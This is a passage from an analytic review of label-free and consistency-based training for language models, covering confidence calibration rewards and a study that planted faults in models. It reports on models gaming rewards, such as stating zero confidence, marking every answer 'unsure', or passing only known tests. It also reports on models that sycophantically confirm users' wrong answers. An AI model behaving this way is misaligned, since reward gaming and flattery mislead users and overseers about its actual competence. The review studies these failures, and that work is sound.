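| 14B, GPQA | 30.6 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 35.6 |

Putting five examples in the prompt raised the 3B model's MMLU-Pro score slightly more than EMPO did, and gave the 7B model about four-fifths of EMPO's gain. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so the models must already have had the ability that the examples brought out. Two of the GPQA scores from before training are also far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, which suggests that many answers didn't name a valid option.

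EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, slightly above the 46.8% it reached when trained with an answer key. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues drew many samples per problem, the original model matched or outperformed the trained one. They conclude that EMPO mainly helps a model select reasoning it had already learned.

These results provide little evidence about free text itself. The training questions were free-form, but the reward compared only short final answers and the tests were multiple-choice. The main experiments measured accuracy, not calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) aims at calibration by rewarding clustering only among correct samples and keeping incorrect ones scattered. Agreement therefore remains a sign of correctness, but the method requires known correct answers.

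### Rewarding closeness to the centre

A geometric reward assumes that samples with similar content lie close together as vectors, so it doesn't need clusters. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) states this hypothesis explicitly. *Semantic Voting* (2025) ranks each response by its average embedding similarity to the others and uses the ranking as a training signal for open-ended tasks. It reports results at least as good as those from having the model grade its own responses, with 0.1% to 5% of the computation.

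Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, took the vectors from inside the model being trained. Their method, Latent-GRPO, uses the hidden state at the last token of each sample:

1. The program scales the vectors of eight samples to length one and averages them to get a first estimate of the centre.
2. It computes each sample's distance from the centre and gives distant samples less weight.
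3. It recalculates the centre with these weights, and repeats this up to five times.
4. It rescales the distances so that the closest sample gets a reward of 1 and the most distant one gets 0.

They justify this with an experiment where a model answered one primary-school word problem 1,000 times. The 913 correct solutions were on average 0.25 from the centre, and the 34 wrong ones were 1.03 from it. The remaining samples presumably got intermediate grades. But with 91% of the samples correct, the centre was bound to be near the correct ones. If 913 samples had shared the same mistake, the centre would presumably have been near those. A more useful test would measure the distances on questions where the majority is wrong.

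Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that Latent-GRPO beat training with an answer key by 2 to 3 points of accuracy on GSM8K for three Qwen3 models. Training took about as long as with the answer key, and roughly half as long as when GPT-4o graded each sample at a limit of two requests per second. The researchers didn't test calibration or truthfulness, and they list open-ended generation as unexplored.

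That comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much any of them improved. The result for Qwen3-1.7B is also strange. It scored only 42% on MATH problems after training with the answer key, but 93% on MATH-500, a subset of the same collection, before training. Either the test conditions differed or something went wrong with the answer-key run.

A separate experiment on five other benchmarks does include the untrained models. Training raised average accuracy from 78.5% to 81.9% for the 4B model and from 59.1% to 61.6% for the 1.7B model, but lowered it from 39.5% to 37.2% for the 0.6B model. On MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, the two larger models gained about 5 points each and the smallest lost 3.

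### Uniform style and vagueness

A model could increase a reward based on embedding similarity without becoming more accurate, because embeddings also reflect wording and format. If all samples start with the same phrase and follow the same outline, their embeddings should move closer together even if their claims still differ.

Latent-GRPO's rescaling may strengthen this effect. It gives 1 to the sample closest to the centre and 0 to the most distant one, however small the differences are. When all eight final answers match, a majority reward would provide no signal, but Latent-GRPO's reward still varies, and it can depend only on the reasoning, the wording or noise. This follows from the formula, but no one has shown that it made the writing uniform in the experiments.

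A geometric reward could also favour vague answers, mainly where the model is unsure. Suppose five of ten samples date the treaty to 1659, four to 1648, and one only to the seventeenth century. For illustration, assume the vectors for the two years have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the vague answer lies halfway between them, with a similarity of 0.87 to each. The average similarity to the other nine samples is then 0.76 for 1659, 0.71 for 1648 and 0.87 for the vague answer, which scores highest. If the split between the two years is seven to two instead, 1659 scores highest, but by less than 0.01.

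The vague answer is true, so precision might improve while the text becomes less useful. EMPO wouldn't favour it at first, because a date implies its century but a century doesn't imply a date, so the vague answer would form its own cluster. But if every sample became equally vague, they would all share one cluster and earn the full reward.

There is evidence for similar effects under other training signals. He and colleagues found that models trained on certainty rewards can score higher by giving very short or repetitive answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a factuality reward with added terms for detail and relevance, to avoid overly short responses. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, claims accepted only by the probe were significantly shorter in most comparisons than those accepted only by the Wikipedia filter, and in a sample of about 100 they tended to be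 less detailed. Tian and colleagues noticed plainer, less conversational sentences after both kinds of training. None of these experiments used a geometric reward, so they make the risk plausible but don't demonstrate it.

To test whether the gain in similarity came from style, one could rewrite all samples in the same style before embedding them and see whether the gain disappears. Counting the specific claims in each answer would show whether the text had become vaguer.

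### Scoring by a second model

In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) instead reward a response when a frozen model from another family assigns high probability to its tokens. Making the trained model more consistent raises this reward only if its responses also become more probable under the frozen model.

They trained small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) on general instructions and had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the responses. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons with their starting versions, counting ties as half. One won 44% of comparisons with a model trained from the same starting point on preference data. The paper describes this as matching the preference-trained model, though the first model lost more often than it won.

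An experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B separates some of the possible causes. When the scoring model had random weights, the trained model won 55.8% of comparisons with its starting version, so some of the gain did not depend on information from the scorer. The trained model won 63.0% when the scorer was a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 70.0% with the best scorer from another model family.

Against the same starting model, RENT, which rewards low token entropy, won 58.0% of comparisons, and cross-model entropy won 71.4%. Against the official instruction-tuned version, RENT won 16%, while the starting model had won 23%. The paper's limitations section says RENT wasn't run, which contradicts the results it reports.

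Win rates measure judges' preferences, and Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that their reward measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is correct. In one of their examples, a trained model answers "No" when asked whether Facebook's corporation changed its name, then gives the new name, Meta Platforms. A second model also can't correct errors that both models share, such as those Ding found in models from two companies. The paper doesn't test calibration. It reports no drift towards the second model's style, but its runs were too short to rule out drift.

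### Teaching a model to decline

Training can also use semantic entropy to select the questions a model should refuse, instead of rewarding agreement directly. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct factual questions from four datasets, without supporting passages. They sampled ten answers per question and computed their semantic entropy. If the entropy exceeded a threshold, the training answer became "I don't know the answer"; otherwise, it was the model's own answer.

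Training on answers like these should mainly reduce errors that vary between samples. A self-consistent error has low entropy, so it enters the training set as an answer the model should give.

To score the result, Tjandra and colleagues introduced the accuracy-engagement distance:

$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D - C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

Here *D* is the number of questions, *C* the number of right answers and *I* the number of wrong ones. A lower AED is better. AED equals the error rate for a model that never refuses and 0.71 for a model that always refuses.

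The paper reports reductions of up to 30.1% relative to an earlier method, R-Tuning-U, which does worse on full-sentence answers because it counts each wording as a different answer. The next table instead compares the trained model with the original. Its last column shows what perfect refusal would achieve, assuming the original answered every question and the new model refused exactly those the original got wrong.

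| Answers and test questions | Original model | Trained with semantic entropy | Perfect refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences, same collection | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.269 |
| Short answers, same collection | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.330 |
| Full sentences, other collections | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.301 |
| Short answers, other collections | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.371 |

Training closed between 14% and 34% of the gap when a 70-billion-parameter model judged which answers meant the same thing. With a smaller entailment model as the judge, scores on full-sentence answers were worse than the original model's. The method also needed some labels, because Tjandra and colleagues trained with nine thresholds and chose the one with the best AED on questions with known answers.

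An and Xu (2025) retested this approach in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* and found that the model refused too often on unfamiliar question sets. They trained on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and tested on three other sets as well. The table gives the percentage of all questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly, so a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer.

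| Training | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| Semantic entropy, supervised | 45.9 | 24.0 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Semantic entropy, GRPO | 35.1 | 47.3 | 13.0 | 46.4 |
| FiSCoRe | 59.4 | 61.7 | 21.7 | 52.4 |

Supervised training on the semantic-entropy labels made the model lose most of its correct answers on the three new sets. Training on the same labels with GRPO preserved many more of them, so part of the loss came from the training method, not from semantic entropy.

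FiSCoRe, An and Xu's own method, judges each answer separately. The model writes an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as a refusal. The model is rewarded for "sure" if at least five of ten samples share the answer's meaning, and for "unsure" otherwise. It gets a second reward if the answer matches the answer key. On a combined measure of answering known questions and refusing unknown ones, FiSCoRe scored highest on all three new sets.

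FiSCoRe also raised the share of correct answers on Pararel by more than 10 points. The model may have learned something, but its training gave it the correct answers to questions of that kind. On the other three sets, the model gave fewer correct answers than before training, so its better combined score came from choosing more carefully when to answer.

A model can easily earn the confidence reward without knowing the answer, either by giving the same wrong answer every time and adding "sure" or by giving scattered wrong answers and adding "unsure". An and Xu included the answer-key reward to prevent uniform wrong answers. When they set its weight to zero, the model used the second strategy and marked almost every answer "unsure".

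## Training stated confidence to match the agreement rate

Every agreement reward discussed so far increases as more samples agree. Training can instead use the agreement rate as a target for the model's stated confidence. If seven of ten samples date the treaty to 1648, training can teach the model to write "70%" next to that date. The confidence reward is highest at 70% and falls equally for overstating and understating agreement.

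This idea adapts earlier methods that train stated confidence with an answer key.

### Scoring confidence against known answers

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced one such method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, writes an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With a confidence of 0.5, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

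Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the expected penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*, the answer's probability of being right. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which grows with *p*. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating *p* as its confidence, so in theory the calibration term does not reduce accuracy.

The paper tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. Two-thirds of the questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs they needed, which gave the model a reason to be unsure. The last column averages results on six question sets that the model wasn't trained on.

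| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward, at almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. On HotpotQA, asking the correctness-only model for an analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

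An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. On those sets, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. RLCR may also be hard to get working on some models. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B several times with a similar reward, but no run changed its stated confidence. In the longest run (437 steps), mean confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They had done little tuning, so this is weak evidence against the method.

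### How models game confidence rewards

Small changes to the RLCR reward can train a model to answer wrongly even when it could answer correctly. For example, if the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could get the best possible score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0, because it would be perfectly calibrated.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards have this flaw. (This is not the Tan who wrote *Too Consistent to Detect*.) Two conditions are enough to avoid the flaw. The reward must be highest on average when the model states the true probability that its answer is right, and at a confidence near 0, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR only just meets the second condition, since both answers earn 0 at a confidence of 0. Doubling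 the weight of the Brier term breaks that condition, because a right answer at a confidence of 0 then earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0.

With the doubled Brier term, the expected reward for an answer with accurately stated confidence is 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. On a question it would get right 30% of the time, the model earns −0.12 on average by giving its best answer and 0 by writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score raises the break-even point from 50% to about 65%.

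Tan and colleagues used several rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed. The table gives accuracy in per cent by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
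| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The doubled Brier term removed about a sixth of the right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. A developer could miss this uneven loss if overall accuracy rose during training. The size of the effect is hard to predict. The same reward did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems, but on another it reduced accuracy from 39–53% to nearly zero.

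Models can game label-free confidence rewards too, as An and Xu's model did by marking nearly every answer "unsure".

### TTCL step by step

Zhang and colleagues, whose calibration tests covered 12 models trained by other label-free methods, designed TTCL (test-time calibration learning) as a version of RLCR without an answer key. It trains directly on the questions of interest:

1. Before training, the model answers each question 32 times. A cache stores the share of samples that gave each answer.
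2. In each pass through the questions, the model writes 32 new responses per question, each with reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence.
3. A response earns an answer reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer in the cache, and 0 otherwise. This reward updates only the reasoning and answer tokens.
4. The response also earns a confidence reward of −(*c* − *s*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *s* is the cached share of its answer. This reward updates only the confidence tokens.
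5. After the pass, the cached shares move 1% of the way towards the shares in the new responses.

Both rewards use GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence.

For the treaty question, suppose the cached shares are 0.7 for 1648, 0.2 for 1659 and 0.1 for 1713. A response that gives 1648 with a confidence of 0.95 loses about 0.06, and one with a confidence of 0.7 loses nothing. The answer reward pushes all responses towards 1648, just as ordinary majority voting would. The model will probably learn to always answer 1648 and state a confidence of about 0.7.

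The answer is still wrong and the samples no longer vary, but the stated confidence still reflects how much they varied before training. The target changes slowly. Even if every new response gave 1648, it would rise from 0.70 to only 0.73 after ten passes and to 0.80 after forty. TTCL used ten passes on most question sets and forty on the smallest, so its targets came mainly from the untrained model's responses.

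Separating the tokens also makes the reward harder to game. Switching to an answer with a low cached share can make the confidence easier to predict, but the confidence reward doesn't directly reinforce the switch. The separation is incomplete because all tokens depend on the same parameters. When Zhang and colleagues removed the answer reward and kept only the confidence reward, calibration remained good but accuracy clearly fell.

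### Results on mathematics and factual questions

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off. In each run, they trained the model on the test questions without the answers. The table shows selected results for stated confidence before and after training.

| Model and question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 80.6% → 86.6% | 0.155 → 0.029 | 0.67 → 0.87 |
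| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 20.4% → 28.3% | 0.739 → 0.065 | 0.65 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 18.8% → 26.7% | 0.789 → 0.145 | 0.62 → 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC | 21.9% → 40.9% | 0.611 → 0.128 | 0.52 → 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 1.4% → 2.4% | 0.912 → 0.081 | 0.48 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 9.6% → 14.8% | 0.873 → 0.190 | 0.62 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 36.9% → 50.2% | 0.451 → 0.335 | 0.52 → 0.64 |

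ECE fell in all 24 combinations of model and question set, and AUROC rose wherever it could be calculated. When Ma and colleagues trained with only a correctness reward, AUROC fell on average.

On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the 4B model's mean confidence fell from 93% to 9.5%, while its accuracy rose only from 1.4% to 2.4%. The model learned to state low confidence on questions it couldn't answer, but learned few new answers. In one of the paper's examples, from Natural Questions, a Qwen3-8B model dated the second season of a television series to March 2017 with 92% confidence. After TTCL, it answered December 2016 with 10% confidence. The correct date was March 2018.

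The SimpleQA result is less impressive than the drop in ECE suggests. At the same accuracy, a model that always stated a confidence of 0 would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.024, both better than the trained model's 0.081 and 0.041. The rise in AUROC suggests that the trained model also learned to distinguish some of the questions it answers correctly from those it gets wrong, but the AUROC estimate is noisy because there are so few right answers.

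For the other sets, a similar comparison is with a model that always states its own average accuracy *a*, which would have a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). TTCL did better than this in eight of twelve cases on mathematics, but in only one of twelve on factual questions. (A developer without labels wouldn't know *a*, so this constant forecast is only a baseline.) On mathematics, the stated confidence was usually informative about individual answers. On factual questions, it often ranked the answers reasonably well, but the numbers were still too high or too low.

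The Qwen models mostly remained overconfident on factual questions, while Llama became underconfident on three of the four sets. Llama's mean confidence on TriviaQA fell from 86% to 17%, although the model was right half the time. Agreement can understate accuracy if the program counts different wordings of a correct answer as separate answers. Sharpening may also have made the model more accurate than its old agreement rates implied.

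The paper's Natural Questions figures for Qwen3-4B can't all be correct. It reports a mean confidence of 42%, an accuracy of 10.6% and an ECE of 0.155, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 0.31 here. The SimpleQA figures don't have this problem.

Zhang and colleagues also trained with RLCR on the mathematics test questions and their correct answers. For Qwen3-4B, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.028 over four sets, compared with 0.112 for TTCL, and an accuracy of 66%, compared with 53%. Both had an AUROC of 0.88. The accuracy gap is hard to interpret because a model trained on the answers to its test questions can memorise them. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare TTCL with the simplest label-free alternative, sampling the untrained model 32 times and reporting the agreement rate. TTCL would still use less compute after training, because it needs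 only one response instead of 32.

Training on the target questions seems to help when calibration doesn't transfer. After RLCR on 14,000 labelled mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.08 on AMC but 0.73 on Natural Questions. TTCL then reduced the Natural Questions ECE to 0.29 without labels. RLCR had also left a Qwen3-4B model underconfident on MATH-500, and TTCL raised its mean confidence from 77% to 91%, close to its accuracy of 90%. On competition mathematics, where the 8B model was already well calibrated, TTCL slightly lowered its AUROC on all three AIME sets.

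TTCL didn't make the models noticeably more truthful on questions they hadn't trained on. On TruthfulQA, the Qwen models' scores changed by about one point or less, and Llama's fell by up to about three and a half points.

### Matching agreement or maximising it

Two further experiments compare using agreement as a confidence target with maximising it. In the first, Zhang and colleagues kept the Brier penalty but replaced the cached share with a yes-or-no label, as in RLCR. The label was 1 if a response matched the majority answer and 0 if it didn't.

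| Model and question set | Accuracy, yes-or-no target | Accuracy, agreement target | ECE, yes-or-no target | ECE, agreement target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 28.3% | 0.595 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 31.3% | 30.8% | 0.450 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 15.5% | 14.8% | 0.751 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 14.0% | 15.3% | 0.847 | 0.330 |

Accuracy was similar under both targets, so nearly all of the difference in ECE comes from confidence. In the treaty question, for example, each response that gives 1648 matches the majority answer, so its confidence target is 1 whether 70% of the samples gave that answer or 40%. A proper scoring rule then trains the model to state the probability that its answer matches the majority. For the most common answer, that probability is close to 1 even when the answer is unlikely to be correct.

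Zhang and colleagues then removed the cache and calculated both rewards from the current responses. They show four AIME 2024 questions on which Qwen3-4B's responses converged on a wrong answer while its mean confidence rose towards 1. The answer reward made the responses more alike, which raised the confidence target. The stated confidence still matched the agreement rate, but training had raised that rate without making the answer more likely to be right.

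These four questions demonstrate the mechanism, but the paper gives no count of how often it occurred. The cache only slows this feedback, so with enough passes the cached share of a repeated wrong answer would also approach 1. Freezing the cache permanently would prevent this, but then the cache, like a frozen teacher, could never improve.

### What the theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that training towards agreement is close to training towards the true chance of being right, provided that the two numbers are close. Let *s* be the agreement rate of a response's answer, *p*\* its true chance of being right, and *c* the stated confidence. The theorem compares the average squared error against each target:

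$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(c-s)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(c-p^*)^2\big]\Big| \le 2\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\,|s - p^*|$$

This holds because the difference between the two squares equals (*p*\* − *s*)(2*c* − *s* − *p*\*), and the second factor is at most 2 in absolute value, since *c*, *s* and *p*\* all lie between 0 and 1.

The same bound would hold if *s* were a random number instead of the agreement rate, though with a larger ε. The two errors cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.5. A supporting result shows that the share measured over many samples converges to the model's long-run share. Linking that share to correctness relies on the assumption that the model's distribution over answers reflects its real uncertainty about which one is right.

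A self-consistent error breaks that assumption. Suppose all 32 initial samples wrongly date the treaty to 1648, and the model states a confidence of 0.6. The agreement rate is 1, but the chance of being right is 0. The answer reward gives no signal while all responses agree, but the confidence reward favours every response that states a confidence above the group's average. Training therefore moves the confidence from 0.6 towards 1. In terms of the theorem, the squared error against the agreement rate falls from 0.16 towards 0, while the squared error against the truth rises from 0.36 towards 1.

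The cache can't help here because it starts with 100% agreement on the wrong answer. If a later response gave 1659, its answer would receive no reward and its confidence target would be 0.

With an answer key, RLCR could at least correct the model's average confidence. If one in eight unanimous answers is wrong, as in the votes that *Reasoning Consensus* collected, the best single confidence for all of them is about 0.87. A model trained with the key can learn this even if it can't identify which answers are wrong. TTCL sets the target for every unanimous answer to 1 because the votes all agree.

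### Agreement against other confidence labels

Xi and colleagues compared the agreement rate with other training targets in a simpler set-up, without reinforcement learning. They had a reasoning model answer TriviaQA questions 20 times each. They then replaced the confidence number in selected responses with a new label and fine-tuned the base version of the model on about 10,000 of these responses. One label was the answer's agreement rate, another was the share of the 20 answers to the question that were correct, and a third came from a probe on the model's hidden states. Only the agreement rate could be computed without knowing the correct answers.

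The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The other sets are three collections of factual questions.

| Confidence label | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Agreement rate | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

Agreement did about as well as the share of right samples, and on a Ministral model it did better on the other sets (0.169 against 0.251). The lack of correct answers was therefore not its main limitation in this test. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a confidence label only to the extent that its internal states already contain the relevant information, and has to memorise the rest question by question. The probe's labels come from those states, so they should be easier to learn. The experiments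 fit this explanation but don't prove it.

The probe still missed many repeated errors, even though it was trained on correct answers. In a separate test, Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in every order, average confidence remained high for all the sources they compared, ranging from 0.65 to 0.89, with the probe at 0.67. An agreement target for the same answers would be close to 1.

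## Consistency training on models with known faults

Training a model to agree with itself can strengthen bad habits, such as telling users they are right, as well as wrong answers. This is hard to measure in an ordinary model, because nobody knows exactly which habits it had beforehand. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 faulty ones, trained these for consistency, and measured whether each fault grew or shrank.

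### Four faults and seven methods

Each model received one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking:** the model satisfies a scoring rule without doing the task, for example by writing a program that only passes the known tests.
- **Emergent misalignment:** after training on subtly risky financial advice, the model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
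- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms a user's answer even if it is wrong.

The sycophancy test asks about the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both. The model first trained on about 20 examples, which included users proposing the correct answer and the model confirming it. In the test, the user proposes a wrong answer and asks if it's right. For instance, the user might say that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. GPT-4o then judges whether the model agrees with the user or corrects them. Before any consistency training, the faulty models agreed 78% of the time on average.

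Five of the seven consistency methods produce pseudo-labels, on which the faulty model then trains:

- Self-confidence draws three samples and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability.
- Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for the answer in three formats and keeps the standard version if at least one of the others matches it.
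- Self-refinement has the model revise its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade its answer from 0 to 5, and the grade becomes part of the training text.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a misleading cue. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the prompt with the cue as it would to the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal states on the prompt with the cue to match those on the plain one.

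None of these uses reinforcement learning with a majority reward. Self-confidence comes closest to a certainty reward, but it selects its labels only once, so the model can't keep raising its own reward over hundreds of steps.

### Which faults grew

The table shows the percentage of runs in which a fault became less common and, in brackets, the average change in percentage points. It covers models of up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control in which the model trained on a single greedy answer to each prompt.

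| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 28% (+2.2) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 61% (−3.9) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 36% (+2.5) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 48% (+0.1) | 24% (+7.8) |
| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 60% (−2.7) | 24% (+6.0) |
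| BCT | 95% (−48.5) | 95% (−17.5) | 70% (−13.2) | 35% (+10.0) |
| ACT | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−17.2) | 30% (+9.5) | 10% (+18.8) |
| Greedy self-training | 70% (−7.1) | 80% (−0.8) | 40% (+1.2) | 30% (−0.7) |

Four of the seven methods reduced reward hacking in most runs, and five reduced emergent misalignment. No method reduced sycophancy in most runs. The five pseudo-label methods did so in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. (The remaining runs include any in which the rate didn't change, so they weren't necessarily all worse.)

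Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, accounts for most of the average increase in sycophancy. Across the five pseudo-label methods, its sycophancy rose by 19.8 points, while that of its instruction-tuned version fell by 0.2. The average increase over all five models was 4.2 points, so the other four averaged close to zero. Developers who apply these methods to a chat model may see little of this increase.

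The large reductions from BCT and ACT are also less impressive than they look, because the trained models scored only 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model that can no longer answer multiple-choice questions may also be unable to carry out a reward hack. It's hard to say how much better models trained with the other methods did on MMLU, because one table gives their average score as about 52% while another, apparently for the same runs, gives 25% to 42% depending on the model.

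The pattern changed again at 70 billion parameters. Reward hacking increased by 23 points on average and didn't fall in any of the ten runs, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models carry out their hacks more coherently, but they treat these results as exploratory.

### When picking the best answer makes a fault worse

Africa and Mani prove a proposition about methods that draw several samples and keep the highest-scoring one. If the probability of showing the fault rises with a sample's score, the selected sample is at least as likely to show the fault as a random one, and this risk never falls as the number of samples increases. If the probability falls with the score, selection has the opposite effect.

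The proof rests on the fact that the highest of *k* scores tends to exceed a single score:

$$\Pr(S_{\max} \le t) = \Pr(S \le t)^k \le \Pr(S \le t)$$

The selected sample shows the fault with probability E[η(*S*ₘₐₓ)], and a random sample shows it with probability E[η(*S*)]. Selection shifts the scores upwards, which makes the fault more likely if η is increasing and less likely if η is decreasing.

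Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of the fault rises steadily from 30% at the lowest score to 70% at the highest. A random sample shows the fault 50% of the time, the best of three 60%, and the best of sixteen 68%. If the probability were 50% at every score, selection would not change how often the fault appears.

The same reasoning applies to wrong answers when the score is agreement, since the highest-scoring samples are wrong whenever the majority answer is.

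In the experiments, however, η was mostly flat. For reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, it ranged from 47% to 56% across tenths of the score distribution under diverse decoding. Choosing among those samples could therefore change the rate by at most 9 points. When Africa and Mani varied the number of samples for Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking fell by 15 to 22 points with a single sample, where there is nothing to select, and by only 7 to 10 points with sixteen. (These sizes are uncertain, because the paper puts the starting rate at 23% for this experiment and at about 76% in an example with the same model and fault.)

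### Training on the model's own answers

If selection explains so little, the change must come largely from retraining on the model's own output. Greedy self-training tests this because it doesn't score, vote on or compare answers. It reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, at least about as often as the pseudo-label methods did. Africa and Mani attribute this to a shift in distribution, meaning that the pseudo-labels as a whole differ from what the model would normally write, so training on them changes the model whichever samples a method picks. They leave the full causal explanation open.

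The control isn't completely neutral, though, because greedy decoding already sharpens the model's output. Random samples from the unmodified distribution would have been a cleaner control, since Sumit and colleagues showed that training on them leaves the proportions of the model's outputs unchanged on average.

For sycophancy, Africa and Mani do attribute the increase to scoring and selection, because greedy self-training left the average rate almost unchanged while most consistency methods raised it. The table only partly supports this. Diverse decoding selects among answers but slightly lowered the average, and self-refinement and self-rewarding raised it even though each produces only one final answer per prompt.

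Multi-view consistency gives the clearest comparison. It uses the same kind of greedy answers as the control, but drops the prompts on which the formats disagree. In matched runs, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control did. This suggests that filtering for agreement itself did some harm, but the result is only just significant (p = 0.042) and would not remain so after correcting for the number of comparisons.

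Selecting samples without measuring agreement had a similar effect. When an independently trained reward model picked the best sample, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points. Reward hacking fell in 13 runs and emergent misalignment in 15. These experiments therefore give little reason to blame agreement itself. The risk seems to come from retraining on a faulty model's output, and agreement is one of several selection signals that can favour the faulty part of that output.

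Africa and Mani think sycophancy is harder to remove than reward hacking because it is more uniform. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. They found that the pseudo-labels of a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models instead of repeated answers from one. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the majority reward itself tended to strengthen whichever behaviour already dominated, especially if the answers were uniform enough to win votes.

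### The case for more consistency

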